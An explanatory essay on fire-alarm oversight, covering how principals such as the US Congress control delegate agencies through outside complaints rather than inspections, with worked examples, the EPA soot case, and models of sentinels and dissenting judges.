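# Fire-alarm oversight: controlling a delegate through other people's complaints

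## Why delegates are hard to watch

Fire-alarm oversight is a way for one party to control another that works on its behalf. The overseer relies on people who see the work or live with its effects to notice problems, and investigates when one of them complains, rather than inspecting the work as it goes along. The name comes from a 1984 argument about how the US Congress controls federal agencies, which contrasted fire alarms with police patrols, meaning inspections that the overseer starts on its own initiative.

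Air pollution law shows why an overseer might want such help. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit certain pollutants in outdoor air, but Congress let the agency choose the limit for soot. The head of the EPA, the Administrator, must use "judgment" to pick a level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The EPA has read those words differently under successive presidents. It kept the annual limit for fine soot at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2020 and cut it to 9 in 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). In November 2025, under a new Administrator, the agency asked the court to strike down its own cut. The court refused in June 2026. Two months later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked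 the Supreme Court to review that decision, according to Chemnick (2026), *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*.

A member of Congress with little time for the question would have had trouble working out which number was right, because even specialists who read the same studies disagreed. The Act provides for a committee of outside experts to advise the agency, and in 2020 that committee could not agree on whether to keep 12. After a fresh review, the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, but a majority recommended something between 8 and 10, while a minority thought 10 to 11 would be acceptable.

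### Hidden action, hidden information and drift

Congress is the *principal*, the party that hands over a task and wants it done its way. The EPA is the *delegate*, the party that does the task and knows more about it. (Economists usually call the delegate the "agent", but that word now often means an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) finds the same relation between patients and their doctors, shareholders and managers, and landlords and sharecroppers. It also treats society as the principal of anyone who pollutes. On that view, the EPA is in the middle of a chain, because it watches the factories and answers to Congress for how well it does so.

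Arrow distinguished two things that a principal may be unable to see. With *hidden action*, the principal cannot see what the delegate does. A patient, for example, cannot check how hard the doctor thought about the case. With *hidden information*, the principal may see the act but lacks the knowledge behind it, and so cannot tell whether it was right. The soot limit is mostly a problem of hidden information, because anyone can look up the number 9, but Congress cannot tell whether a fair reading of the evidence leads to it. The two problems often occur together, as they do here, since how carefully the agency read the evidence is hidden action.

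Asking the delegate for information is unreliable. Bengt Holmström saw this in a first job at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate that wanted data from its factories for a computer model to advise headquarters on where to invest. Holmström (2016) recalled in the economics Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that people at the factories wanted to know which numbers to supply to get their own plans funded. Holmström recommended giving up on the model.

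The principal fears *drift*, the gap between what the delegate does and what the principal would want if it knew what the delegate knows. A delegate that surprises or annoys its principal has not necessarily drifted, since the principal might have chosen the same thing with the same knowledge. A move from 12 to 9 could be drift or the end of drift, and the principal can't tell which from the numbers alone. Politics adds a further difficulty because the principal also changes. The legislators who wrote a law leave office, and their successors may want something else from it.

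### Why paying for results is not enough

One response is to forget about the conduct and reward the result. If the air gets cleaner, the agency gets a bigger budget.

One reason delegates are hard to watch is that results depend partly on luck. Wind, rain or a recession that shuts factories can clear the air whatever the regulator does. The same problem arises in business. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to Holmström's prize, notes that pay tied to profits or share prices can reward managers for luck. A delegate that dislikes risk will also want compensation for accepting pay that depends on luck, so the principal ends up paying extra because its measure of performance is imprecise.

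Comparison with others can filter out some of the luck. When oil prices rise, nearly every oil company does well, so a board could pay its chief executive only for doing better than the rest. Many boards don't, and VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* discusses this gap between theory and practice. One explanation is poor governance. Holmström's lecture offers a more charitable one for oil companies, that executives would make worse investment decisions if the oil price didn't affect their pay. A national regulator such as the EPA is hard to judge by comparison because no other agency does the same job in the same country under the same weather.

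Results also come late. The EPA issued its tighter soot limit in March 2024, and a federal district court has given it until February 6, 2027 to name the areas that violate the limit, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, an announcement by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that considers the ruling a victory. Cleaning up those areas will take longer, and any health gains will come later still. The Administrator who set the limit has already left office. Companies can deal with delay by making executives wait before they sell their shares, and Holmström calls the quick sales that firms allowed in the 1990s "clearly unsound". It is hard to think of an equivalent for an official who leaves when the presidency changes hands.

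Even a measure that is prompt and unaffected by luck can be the wrong one. Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts to raise their bonuses. Some tasks can't be measured at all. The Academy's example is a researcher hired to invent a new technology. Nobody can specify the invention beforehand, and a court may be unable to verify its quality afterwards. "An adequate margin of safety" is hard to specify and verify in much the same way. Arrow found it telling that doctors' fees don't depend on whether the patient recovers, even though doctors fit the theory of principals and delegates almost perfectly.

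### What watching costs

All this pushes the principal back towards the conduct itself, and watching conduct is expensive in three ways.

First, checking a delegate's work takes time. The EPA announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider the soot limit and finished in March 2024. In between, it produced a supplement to its scientific assessment and a new policy assessment, and it took advice from its expert committee. A principal that wanted to check the decision properly would have to work through much of that record.

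The principal would also need the expertise to understand the delegate's work. Lack of expertise is a large part of why principals delegate, and a principal that learned enough to check every judgment could nearly do the job itself. Hiring experts is only a partial solution, because the principal then has to judge the experts. If they disagree, as the members of the soot committee did, the principal still has no answer.

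Watching a delegate also takes time from the principal's other work. A committee that spends a month on soot can't spend that month on drug approvals, aviation or new legislation, and the more tasks a principal has delegated, the more work each month of watching displaces. A sensible principal therefore stops inspecting when another hour would do more good elsewhere, and at that point some drift will usually remain.

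People who delegate to AI agents face the same monitoring problem on a smaller scale. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and asks it to earn $1 million from online retail within months. The user delegated the task to save effort, and would save none by checking every step. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on systems whose decisions people cannot interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

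### When a further signal is worth using

A principal who cannot fully inspect a delegate's work can still draw on a great deal of partial, second-hand and unreliable information. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) worked out when such information is useful. In the model, the principal sees an outcome that depends partly on the delegate's hidden action and partly on luck, and pays the delegate based on that outcome. A contract that also uses a second, free signal can benefit both sides if and only if the signal provides some information about the delegate's action that the outcome does not.

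In an invented example, a legislature pays an agency to inspect the factories in a valley. The legislature can see smog, but not whether the agency is diligent or slack. The weather makes 30% of years smoggy even when the agency is diligent, and 60% are smoggy when it is slack. Residents live near the factory gates and notice, rather unreliably, whether inspectors come. They report seeing no inspectors in 20% of years when the agency is diligent and 60% when it is slack, whether or not the year is smoggy.

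| What the legislature learns | Chance if diligent | Chance if slack | Diligent : slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoggy year | 30% | 60% | 1 : 2 |
| Smoggy year, residents saw inspectors | 24% | 24% | 1 : 1 |
| Smoggy year, residents saw no inspectors | 6% | 36% | 1 : 6 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one kind of conduct over the other. Smog is weak evidence of slackness when we don't know whether inspectors were seen. It is quite strong evidence if no inspectors were seen, and favours neither kind of conduct if they were.

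If the legislature fines the agency after every smoggy year, a diligent agency pays in 30% of years and a slack one in 60%. If it fines the agency only when smog coincides with a report of no inspectors, those figures drop to 6% and 36%. Slacking adds 30 percentage points to the risk of a fine under both rules, so the same fine deters it equally well, but under the second rule a diligent agency is fined for bad weather much less often.

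Many signals would not help at all. Suppose the local newspaper prints angry letters in half of all smoggy years, however the agency behaved. If the legislature fined the agency only when letters appeared, it would fine a diligent agency in 15% of years and a slack one in 30%. That gap is half what it was when smog alone triggered the fine, so the legislature would have to double the fine to keep the same deterrent. The diligent agency would then pay as much on average as before, in fewer but larger fines. The letters respond only to the smog, which the legislature could see for itself. Holmström's lecture makes the same point with burglary insurance. If a householder's care affects whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglars take, the insurer learns nothing more about that care from the size of the loss, and should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest.

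A signal can also be useful because it reveals something about luck. In one example from the 1979 paper, a repairman looks after a machine that can also fail because of a part he doesn't control. If the owner can find out which part broke, the owner should pay the repairman more when that part was at fault. In the valley, a reliable weather record would be useful in a similar way.

Holmström proved that even a very noisy signal can be useful, a surprising result because noise might be expected to make the delegate's pay riskier. The principal can give the signal a small enough weight that it improves incentives without, at the margin, adding risk, so even casual supervision has some value. The proof relies on a mathematical shortcut that is not always valid. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) extended the analysis to cases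 where the shortcut may fail. The shortcut is not needed when the choice is between only two kinds of conduct, as in the valley.

A more practical limitation is that the theorem shows only that a signal's value is above zero, not how large it is, and collecting real signals costs money. Holmström mentioned two ways to save money by giving up some information. The principal can look into the delegate's conduct only after a sufficiently bad outcome, or decide at random whether to look.

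The theorem does not require the principal to do the observing. In the example, the legislature spent nothing on the residents, who were already at the factory gates. A third party that observes the delegate and may report to the principal is a *sentinel*. Patients can be sentinels for a health ministry, and employees for the shareholders of their company. But the theorem assumes that the principal and delegate both observe the signal directly, whereas a sentinel chooses whether to report and what to say.

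### The need for a sanction

Better information about a delegate can substitute for a harsher penalty up to a point, but with no penalty at all, the delegate would slack even if the information were always right. Suppose slacking saves the valley's agency trouble that it values at 3 units. If the legislature fines the agency based on smog alone, slacking raises the risk of a fine by 30 percentage points, so the fine must be at least 10 units to deter it (0.3 × 10 = 3). If the law caps fines at 8 units, smog alone will not keep the agency diligent. Fining the agency whenever residents report no inspectors, whether or not there is smog, widens the gap to 40 points. A fine of 7.5 units is then enough, though a diligent agency will pay it in one year out of five.

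In theory, a principal with poor information could rely on a tiny chance of a ruinous punishment to keep a delegate in line. The Academy remarks that this is "not quite what legal contracts in modern societies look like".

Delegates can face sanctions other than fines. Arrow complained that the models of the time covered almost nothing but money and were only starting to include dismissal, while much of what keeps professionals honest is reputation and the ethics they learn in training. Congress can overrule an agency by statute, narrow its powers or cut its budget. But all of these require votes, and an agency that doubts Congress has the votes has less to fear from being found out.

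The valley example was also simple because the residents had no stake in what the legislature did with their reports. The parties to the soot case do have a stake. An industry group might fight almost any tighter limit, and a health group might fight almost any looser one. If so, their complaints would carry little more information about how well the EPA had judged the evidence than the letters in the newspaper did. Yet these groups have often read the record, and Congress mostly has not. When can a principal rely on other people's reports instead of watching the delegate itself?

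## The 1984 argument that alarms beat patrols

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress usually does better to rely on other people's complaints about agencies than to inspect the agencies itself. They argued that members have good reasons to wait for complaints, and that complaints also keep agencies closer to what Congress wants.

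### The charge of neglect

The paper replied to an old charge that Congress neglected oversight. In 1885 Woodrow Wilson ranked "vigilant oversight of administration" as high as legislation. By the late 1960s political scientists were calling oversight "Congress's neglected function", as McGrath recounts in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* (2012). Critics noted that Congress held few oversight hearings, gave agencies' budgets and appointments only a perfunctory look, and often seemed ignorant of what the agencies did. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), listed these observations but disputed the critics' conclusions.

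Some scholars attributed the neglect to policy having become too complex for Congress to supervise. Others thought that Congress wanted to keep the agencies out of politics, or that its committees were too decentralised to do the job. McCubbins and Schwartz rejected all of these explanations, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of graduate students' notes on the paper. McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?*, a 1999 restatement of the 1984 argument, includes another explanation from Louis Fisher, a scholar of Congress. Fisher pointed out that everyone in Congress shares the benefits of good oversight, so no single member has much reason to do the work.

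McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics had counted only patrols, such as a committee checking a sample of an agency's recent decisions for mistakes. The critics had missed alarms, the channels Congress sets up for others to complain. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, extended "fire-alarm oversight" to include an agency's reports about itself, but the term usually refers to complaints from outside the agency.

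Congress does much of the work of setting up the alarms long before anyone complains. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce that they are considering a new rule, take comments from anyone with an interest, and connect their decision to the evidence. A trade association or an environmental group can therefore follow a rule as it develops and call a member of Congress at any point, or sue. McCubbins notes that when courts enforce the procedures, Congress doesn't have to. A count of oversight hearings would not include these procedures, complaints or lawsuits.

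### Why legislators prefer alarms

The argument starts from the assumption that members of Congress want to be re-elected and are short of time. A member who goes on patrol may spend weeks on an agency's files and find nothing, or find a real violation that no constituent has noticed or cares about, which is almost as bad for winning votes. A complaint spares the member the search, and it comes from someone who cares enough to complain and may be grateful to the member who fixes the problem. This partly answers Fisher's puzzle, because one member can take credit for helping a constituent even if all of Congress benefits from a better-behaved agency.

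A second assumption is that members can make use of what they hear. McCubbins argues that they need not master the technical details of a policy, only learn enough to infer whether the agency is serving their interests. In the soot case, a senator who could never choose between 9 and 10 micrograms might still learn something from a complaint that the EPA had ignored its own expert committee. The senator would then have one specific claim to check. (Whether to believe people who have a stake in the answer is a harder problem, which McCubbins took up later with Arthur Lupia.)

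The argument also depends on agencies fearing what Congress will do once alerted. Barry Weingast called this threat "the big club behind the door", and officials who expect Congress to act on it will try not to provoke lawmakers. But Congress may lack the votes to act, even when a complaint is accurate. As McCubbins concedes, an agency can sometimes protect its policy by pleasing either chamber or the president.

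McCubbins and Schwartz claimed that alarms not only suit legislators but also serve the goals of the laws Congress passes better than patrols do. One reason is that those goals are often vague. An inspector sent to check whether the soot limit leaves "an adequate margin of safety" would have trouble recognising a violation. If residents near a steelworks complain that the limit leaves them ill, Congress has a concrete case and can decide whether the limit meets the standard it intended. Complaints also identify who was hurt and by which decision, which McCubbins argues lets Congress aim its rewards and sanctions more precisely.

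The point about vague goals is good, but it can make alarms look better than they are. If a violation is whatever people complain about, alarms will find nearly every violation by definition. A fair comparison has to measure drift by a standard that doesn't depend on complaints.

### One hundred decisions

Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions in a year and 5 are violations, meaning Congress would want to correct them if it knew the facts. Inspecting a decision takes 1 unit of effort and always shows whether it is a violation. Congress can inspect 10 decisions at random, or it can wait for complaints and investigate each one.

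The people affected by the decisions complain about 90% of the violations, an average of 4.5 justified complaints. Each violation that draws no complaint is a *missed alarm*. The same people also complain about 10% of the 95 sound decisions. These 9.5 complaints are *false alarms*, because they concern conduct that Congress would not want to correct.

| | Patrol | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 10 | 14 |
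| Violations found, on average | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Inspections per violation found | 20 | about 3 |
| Chance of catching a given violation | 10% | 90% |

The alarms find nine times as many violations with 40% more work, even though about two thirds of the complaints are false. Congress would have to inspect 90 decisions at random to find as many. If it could make only 10 inspections and picked 10 of the 14 complaints at random, it would still find about 3.2 violations, over six times as many as the patrol.

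Alarms beat patrols here because the sentinels complain more often about violations than about sound decisions. If they complained about 14% of each, Congress would again make 14 inspections but would expect to find only 0.7 violations, the same as if it had picked 14 decisions at random. Sentinels who complain about everything don't help either, because Congress would then have to inspect all 100 decisions.

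The prospect of an alarm will also deter some drift by itself, according to Bawn's (1994) summary of the 1984 claim in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*. Suppose a violation is worth 2 units to the agency, and the agency loses 5 if Congress catches it. Under the patrol, the expected loss is 10% of 5, or 0.5, so the agency does better to violate. Under the alarms, it is 90% of 5, or 4.5, so the agency does better to comply.

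With these stakes, the agency complies whenever the chance of being caught is above 40%. A patrol would have to inspect more than 40 of the 100 decisions every year to reach that level. The sentinels could deter violations by reporting just over 40% of them, provided that Congress followed up each report.

Once the agency complies, all 100 decisions are sound, but the sentinels still complain about 10 of them. Congress therefore makes 10 inspections a year and never finds a violation. It might reasonably conclude that the complaints are worthless and stop reading them, and the agency would then benefit from violations again. Alarms deter violations only if the principal keeps investigating complaints it expects to be false.

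### What complaints cost, and who can afford them

The example includes only what Congress spends. Somebody also had to read the agency's decisions, gather the facts and perhaps hire a lawyer, and the agency had to answer the complaint. Alarms shift much of the work and expense of oversight from the legislature to other people, and a legislator may be happy with that even when it is worse for society as a whole.

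How much this matters depends on the resources a complaint takes. Finding 4.5 violations takes 90 inspections by patrol and 14 by alarm, so alarms save 76 inspections, or about 5.4 for each of the 14 complaints. Alarms therefore still use fewer resources overall if a complaint takes less than 5.4 times as much as an inspection. A letter from someone who already lives with the problem would fall well below that limit, but a lawsuit over a federal rule might not. The calculation also leaves out any harm to the agency's work. According to *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, outside monitoring can make officials "excessively worried" about an investigation.

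McCubbins sees an advantage in the expense of taking part in an agency's proceedings, because a group that pays shows how seriously it takes the outcome. The expense probably does discourage some frivolous complaints, but it must also discourage serious ones from people who can't afford to make them.

Alarms therefore favour groups that are already organised, and McCubbins admits that participation may be "stacked". He argues that this does not hurt members of Congress politically, because scattered groups that fail to complain are also unlikely to influence elections. This convincingly explains why legislators tolerate lopsided alarms, but it offers little reassurance to people outside the organised groups. Much of the 1984 argument concerns the interests of legislators, which may differ from those of the public.

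A better reply is that Congress can make it easier for some groups to complain. Bawn notes that it can make an agency more accessible to the groups it wants to help. For instance, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made federal agencies publish the environmental effects of their projects and made it easier for environmental groups to sue. In 1971 a court held that the Atomic Energy Commission had to comply. McCubbins credits the law with effectively halting the construction of new nuclear plants, and reports that nobody ordered one between 1978 and 1985. Rising costs and weaker growth in demand for electricity also hurt the industry at the time, so the law was probably only part of the cause. Congress can also pay for complaints. Lupia and McCubbins mention federal agencies that set up offices to help consumers challenge agency proposals in court.

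But environmental groups had become much better organised and more politically powerful during the 1960s, before Congress gave them the new law. If that is typical, legislators will create fire alarms mostly for groups that already have political influence.

### Control and neglect look alike

The argument set out to explain why Congress held so few hearings, and this is also its most difficult problem. Weingast and Moran had pointed out in 1982 that if agencies behave well because they fear Congress, Congress will seldom need to hold a hearing. But a Congress that had no idea what agencies were doing would also hold few hearings. The lack of hearings, the critics' favourite evidence, therefore couldn't settle whether Congress was in control, and it couldn't support McCubbins and Schwartz either.

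In the example of the 100 decisions, successful deterrence and undetected violations can look almost the same to Congress. When the alarms deter every violation, Congress receives 10 complaints a year, all of them false. If the agency instead commits its 5 violations where the sentinels can't see them, the sentinels complain only about sound decisions, roughly 9.5 of the 95. Congress again receives about 10 complaints and finds nothing wrong.

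Weingast and Moran looked for other evidence in the record of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. During the 1970s the FTC took on oil companies, cereal makers and advertising aimed at children. In 1979 senators denounced it at hearings, and Congress then halted some of its work and curbed its powers. Observers usually took this to mean that Congress had finally caught a runaway agency.

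The authors found that Congress had encouraged most of the FTC activity it later objected to. The Senate subcommittee in charge of the FTC had changed, and after the 1976 election only two of its six members had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average score from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates legislators, dropped from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC already had many cases under way and could not change direction as fast.

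To test for control before the break, Weingast and Moran compared the subcommittee's scores with the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases came under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under older statutes such as the fur and wool labelling laws. They concluded that the agency was remarkably sensitive to its overseers even when no hearings took place.

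Terry Moe, another political scientist, criticized this evidence in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a companion set of student notes, Moe argued that the FTC's transformation owed much more to President Nixon, who appointed two successive chairmen to clear out political appointees and turn it into an active consumer agency. Moe also considered the statistical results spurious. This objection is reasonable, since a popular consumer movement could have influenced both the senators and the agency without either controlling the other. Even if the subcommittee was in control, the study can't show that alarms were responsible. Weingast and Moran thought that Congress worked through budgets, appointments and informal monitoring by its staff, and such monitoring is closer to a patrol.

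Moe objected more generally that the theorists had shown how Congress could control agencies but not that it would. Members seeking reelection have little reason to correct an agency merely because it has drifted. On this view, alarms bring action against agencies that attract political attention and leave others with plenty of discretion. McCubbins could accept much of this, since he had argued that members prefer alarms because they point to trouble that voters care about. But then Congress will let drift persist when no voter cares about it, which is hard to call control.

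A third explanation for a quiet Congress is that an agency may want what its overseers want, which would make a hearing a waste of time. McGrath modeled this idea and tested it on congressional hearings from 1947 to 2006. As the model predicted, committees held more hearings when they were further from the executive branch ideologically, but only under certain conditions. This suggests that at least some of the silence reflects agreement. The rest could still reflect ignorance, because a committee that trusts an agency has little reason to check whether its trust is misplaced.

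Scholars still disagree about how much oversight Congress does. Kriner (2009) complained that Congress often fails to carry out vigorous, sustained oversight, while Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found much more oversight than earlier scholars had recognised. More activity would weaken the charge of neglect, but counting hearings doesn't show whether legislators know enough to judge an agency. Lupia and McCubbins proposed a more useful test. They argued that if legislators keep the power to reward and punish, delegation amounts to abdication only when legislators know too little to tell an agency's helpful actions from its harmful ones.

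### Random inspections, audits and elections

Random inspection, the simplest kind of patrol, can help tell control from neglect because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If Congress adds 10 random inspections to its investigations of complaints, and the agency is hiding 5 violations among its 100 decisions, the inspections have about a 42% chance of finding at least one in the first year and about an 80% chance over three years. Ten inspections are far too few to deter the agency in this example, but they may be enough to reveal that the alarms don't work.

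An audit is usually a patrol that the principal pays a specialist to carry out. Congress created the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, in 1921 to examine the agencies' books at the end of each financial year, whether or not anybody had complained. The office also investigates at the request of individual members. When a constituent's complaint prompts the request, the auditors are responding to an alarm, even though they may do the same work as in a routine audit.

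Elections are a poor fire alarm because voters judge legislators rather than the agency, and they do so every few years with one vote that covers everything from taxes to wars. Someone who thinks the soot limit is too loose can vote against a senator but can't give the reason on the ballot. Older research on Congress, as McGrath describes it, found that voters hardly noticed whether their representatives conducted oversight. Elections matter to fire-alarm oversight mainly because they give members a reason to answer complaints, especially from people who can affect the result.

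## When a complaint deserves belief

In the example of the 100 decisions, Congress investigated every complaint, though about two thirds were false. Whether that is sensible depends on how often complaints are true, how much time and money an investigation takes, and how much a correction is worth. It also depends on why people complain, because a sentinel can gain from misleading the principal.

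### How much a complaint should change the principal's mind

Before anyone complains, a given decision has a 5% chance of being a violation. Bayes' rule is used to update that probability after a complaint. On average, 4.5 of the 14 complaints that Congress receives are justified, so a decision that draws a complaint has a 32% chance of being a violation.

Suppose an inspection costs Congress 2 and correcting a violation is worth 10 to it. Following up a complaint is then worth 3.2 on average, which is more than the inspection costs, so Congress should do it. If the sentinels complain about 30% of sound decisions instead of 10%, the average gain is less than the cost.

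| | 10% of sound decisions draw a complaint | 30% of sound decisions draw a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Justified complaints | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| Chance that a complaint is right | 32% | 14% |
| Average gain from following one up | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Cost of following one up | 2 | 2 |
| Sensible response | Investigate | Ignore |

The sentinels spot violations equally well in both cases, but in the noisier one Congress does best to ignore all 33 complaints, including the 4.5 that are right. With these costs, ignoring complaints becomes the better choice once the sentinels complain about roughly 19% of sound decisions.

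Whether a complaint is worth investigating also depends on how often the agency breaks the rules. The agency could commit 7 violations in every 100 decisions before complaints from the noisier sentinels became worth investigating. Even complaints from the quieter sentinels stop being worth investigating if violations fall to 2 in 100, which may happen once the alarms have deterred the agency.

Combining complaints can help. Suppose two groups watch the same decisions, each complains about 90% of violations and 30% of sound decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both groups will complain about 81% of violations but only 9% of sound decisions. A decision that draws complaints from both is a violation 32% of the time, the same as with one group of sentinels that complain less often. But if the second group only repeats the first group's complaints, it adds no information.

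### Why a sentinel would tell the truth

These percentages depend on assumptions about how the sentinels behave. Lupia and McCubbins asked when a legislature can learn from a sentinel that is free to lie.

In their model, an agency has proposed a policy to replace an existing one. Policies lie along a line, and everyone prefers whichever of the two is closer to their own ideal point. The legislature knows where the existing policy lies but may not know where the proposal does. (A policy's position represents its consequences, so the legislature can know that the new soot limit is 9 without knowing where that limit lies on the line.) The sentinel knows the proposal's position and tells the legislature that the proposal is either better or worse for the legislature than the existing policy. With some probability, a third party called the verifier then reveals the truth, and a sentinel caught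 lying is penalized. The legislature can then spend resources to inspect the proposal itself before accepting or rejecting it.

Lupia and McCubbins found four conditions that can help the legislature learn from the sentinel. Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if none of them holds, the legislature learns nothing.

One condition is shared interests. The legislature can treat a sentinel's message as true if it is certain that the sentinel wants the same outcome. If it is certain that the sentinel wants the opposite outcome, it should treat the message as uninformative, even though the message may be true. Bawn objected that such allies are hard to find in regulation. The groups that win or lose from a rule usually hold more extreme views than either Congress or the agency, and Congress knows it. Most members would know what the National Coal Association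 or an environmental group like the Sierra Club wants from an air quality standard.

A penalty for lying can make even a biased sentinel informative. In an example from *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), the agency has proposed either policy X or policy Y, and the legislature doesn't know which. The sentinel receives $11 if the legislature keeps the existing policy, $19 if it accepts X and $24 if it accepts Y. The sentinel would gain $8 by talking the legislature into a harmful X and $13 by talking it into a harmful Y, so a guaranteed $10 penalty deters the first lie but not the second. If the sentinel says the proposal is better than the existing policy, the legislature can rule out a harmful X but not a harmful Y.

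The penalty thus stops only the lies that matter least to the sentinel. It also has to be likely enough to deter lying. If lies are exposed only one time in four, a $10 penalty costs a liar $2.50 on average, which is too little to deter either lie. In Congress the penalty is often a lost reputation, since a lobbyist caught giving members false information may lose access to them. A group that expects to need Congress again next year has more to lose than one formed to fight a single rule.

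A visible cost can also be informative. Lupia and McCubbins mainly considered what the agency pays to make a proposal. If a proposal costs the agency $100, the change must be worth at least $100 to it, so the legislature can rule out trivial changes. A costly complaint is harder to interpret, because a company may care as much about a sound decision that hurts its profits as about a real violation.

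If someone else might verify the sentinel's claim, the legislature may learn the truth in time, and the sentinel has less reason to lie. The verifier also needs a reason to be honest, such as its own penalty for lying or a known conflict of interest with the sentinel. Lupia and McCubbins therefore recommend encouraging competition between informed opponents. In the soot case, a health group and an industry group could each point out what the other had left out. This works best on issues that matter to several informed groups. If only one side of a dispute has the money to read the record, its rivals can't check what it says.

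*Who Controls?* uses the same idea to compare legislatures. In the United States, the two chambers, the president and rival committees have reasons to check each other's claims. Lupia and McCubbins judged that ordinary members of the British Parliament had the fewest such checks, with Japan in between. British party leaders also controlled their members' re-election prospects, which made it harder for members to act on what they learned. The comparison is based on how the institutions were structured in 1994 and does not measure what legislators knew.

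### When delegation amounts to abdication

Lupia and McCubbins conclude that delegation can leave a legislature worse off than the existing policy only if five things are true at once: the delegate has expertise the legislature lacks; the two want different outcomes; the legislature cannot reliably choose a like-minded delegate; the legislature would need too many resources to acquire the expertise itself; and the conditions for learning are absent and the legislature can't create them.

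Failure requires all five conditions, but the first four are common, as Lupia and McCubbins acknowledge, so failure depends almost entirely on whether the legislature can learn from others. Even a legislature that learns something from a complaint may not learn enough to act on it. In the example of the 100 decisions, Congress should still ignore a complaint from the noisier sentinels, even though it raises the chance of a violation from 5% to 14%.

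The model also lets the legislature reject a proposal simply by choosing the existing policy. But Congress can often block an agency's rule only by passing a law, so it may need much stronger evidence than the model implies before it acts.

### Dissenting judges

American courts are a good place to study alarms because judges issue them in writing and researchers can see how other judges respond. The federal courts of appeals hear cases in panels of three judges drawn at random. The Supreme Court can review few of their decisions, and it can't patrol because it has to wait for someone to bring it a case. An outvoted judge can publish a dissent, which serves as a fire alarm if it shows that the majority ignored the Supreme Court's doctrine.

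In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Cross and Tiller tested whether the presence of a potential dissenter makes the majority follow legal doctrine. They studied D.C. Circuit rulings from 1991 to 1995 that cited the *Chevron* doctrine, which told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024. They classified judges by the party of the president who appointed them, and agency policies as liberal or conservative according to who challenged them.

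The revealing cases were those in which accepting the agency's reading went against the majority's politics. In these cases, panels drawn entirely from one party accepted the reading 7 times out of 21 (33%), while panels with one judge from the other party accepted it 47 times out of 76 (62%). The difference is large, but 21 cases is a small sample. Rejecting a reading was also not always disobedience, because *Chevron* let courts reject readings that contradicted a clear law.

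Cross and Tiller doubted that fear of the Supreme Court explained the whole difference. The Court had a Republican majority throughout the period, so Republican panels had little reason to expect it to reverse their conservative rulings, yet they often accepted liberal policies. Perhaps the third judge made the other two notice that their reasoning was weak. In that case the sentinel restrains the delegate directly, without having to alert the principal. Scholars still disagree about the theory. Kim, another legal scholar, rejected it, and Linkous and Tiller defended it against Kim in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*.

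### Crying wolf without lying

*Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) showed that people can stop listening to a whistleblower who, unlike the boy who cried wolf, always tells the truth.

The model has a lower court, a higher court and a potential dissenter. Cases might differ, for example, in how intrusive a police search was. The lower court wants to strike down searches that the higher court would uphold, and doing so is a more serious violation the further the search falls below the higher court's threshold. The higher court sees the ruling and any dissent, but must spend resources on a review to learn the facts. The lower court and the potential dissenter don't know how much a review would require. Because a review reveals the facts, a dissenter gains nothing by objecting to a ruling that the higher court would uphold, so every dissent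 is honest.

The threat of a dissent makes the lower court comply more often, up to a limit. Beyond it, the lower court cares enough about the outcome to risk review, since the higher court may be too busy to take the case even if it knows about the violation. A dissenter who objects to these milder violations can't prevent them. The extra dissents also mean that the average dissent signals a less serious violation, so the higher court reviews a smaller share of the cases with dissents. The lower court then has less to fear from any dissent and stops complying in some cases where it otherwise would have.

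In Beim and colleagues' illustrations, intrusiveness is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lower court would like to strike down every search, and the higher court would strike down only those above 0.8, so they disagree about every search below 0.8. The model's formulas imply that, with no dissenter, the lower court complies in about 27% of those disputed cases. A dissenter who objects only to fairly serious violations can raise compliance to 55%, because a dissent would have a 36% chance of leading to a review. If the dissenter objects to every violation, the chance of review falls to 26% and compliance falls to 35%.

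A judge with extreme views will dissent too often, but so will even a judge who shares the higher court's views exactly and takes its burdens into account. By the time the judge decides whether to dissent, the lower court has already ruled, and one more dissent looks worthwhile in that case. The judge doesn't consider how a habit of dissenting affects the lower court's willingness to comply in the first place. The higher court would do better with a judge slightly more tolerant than itself.

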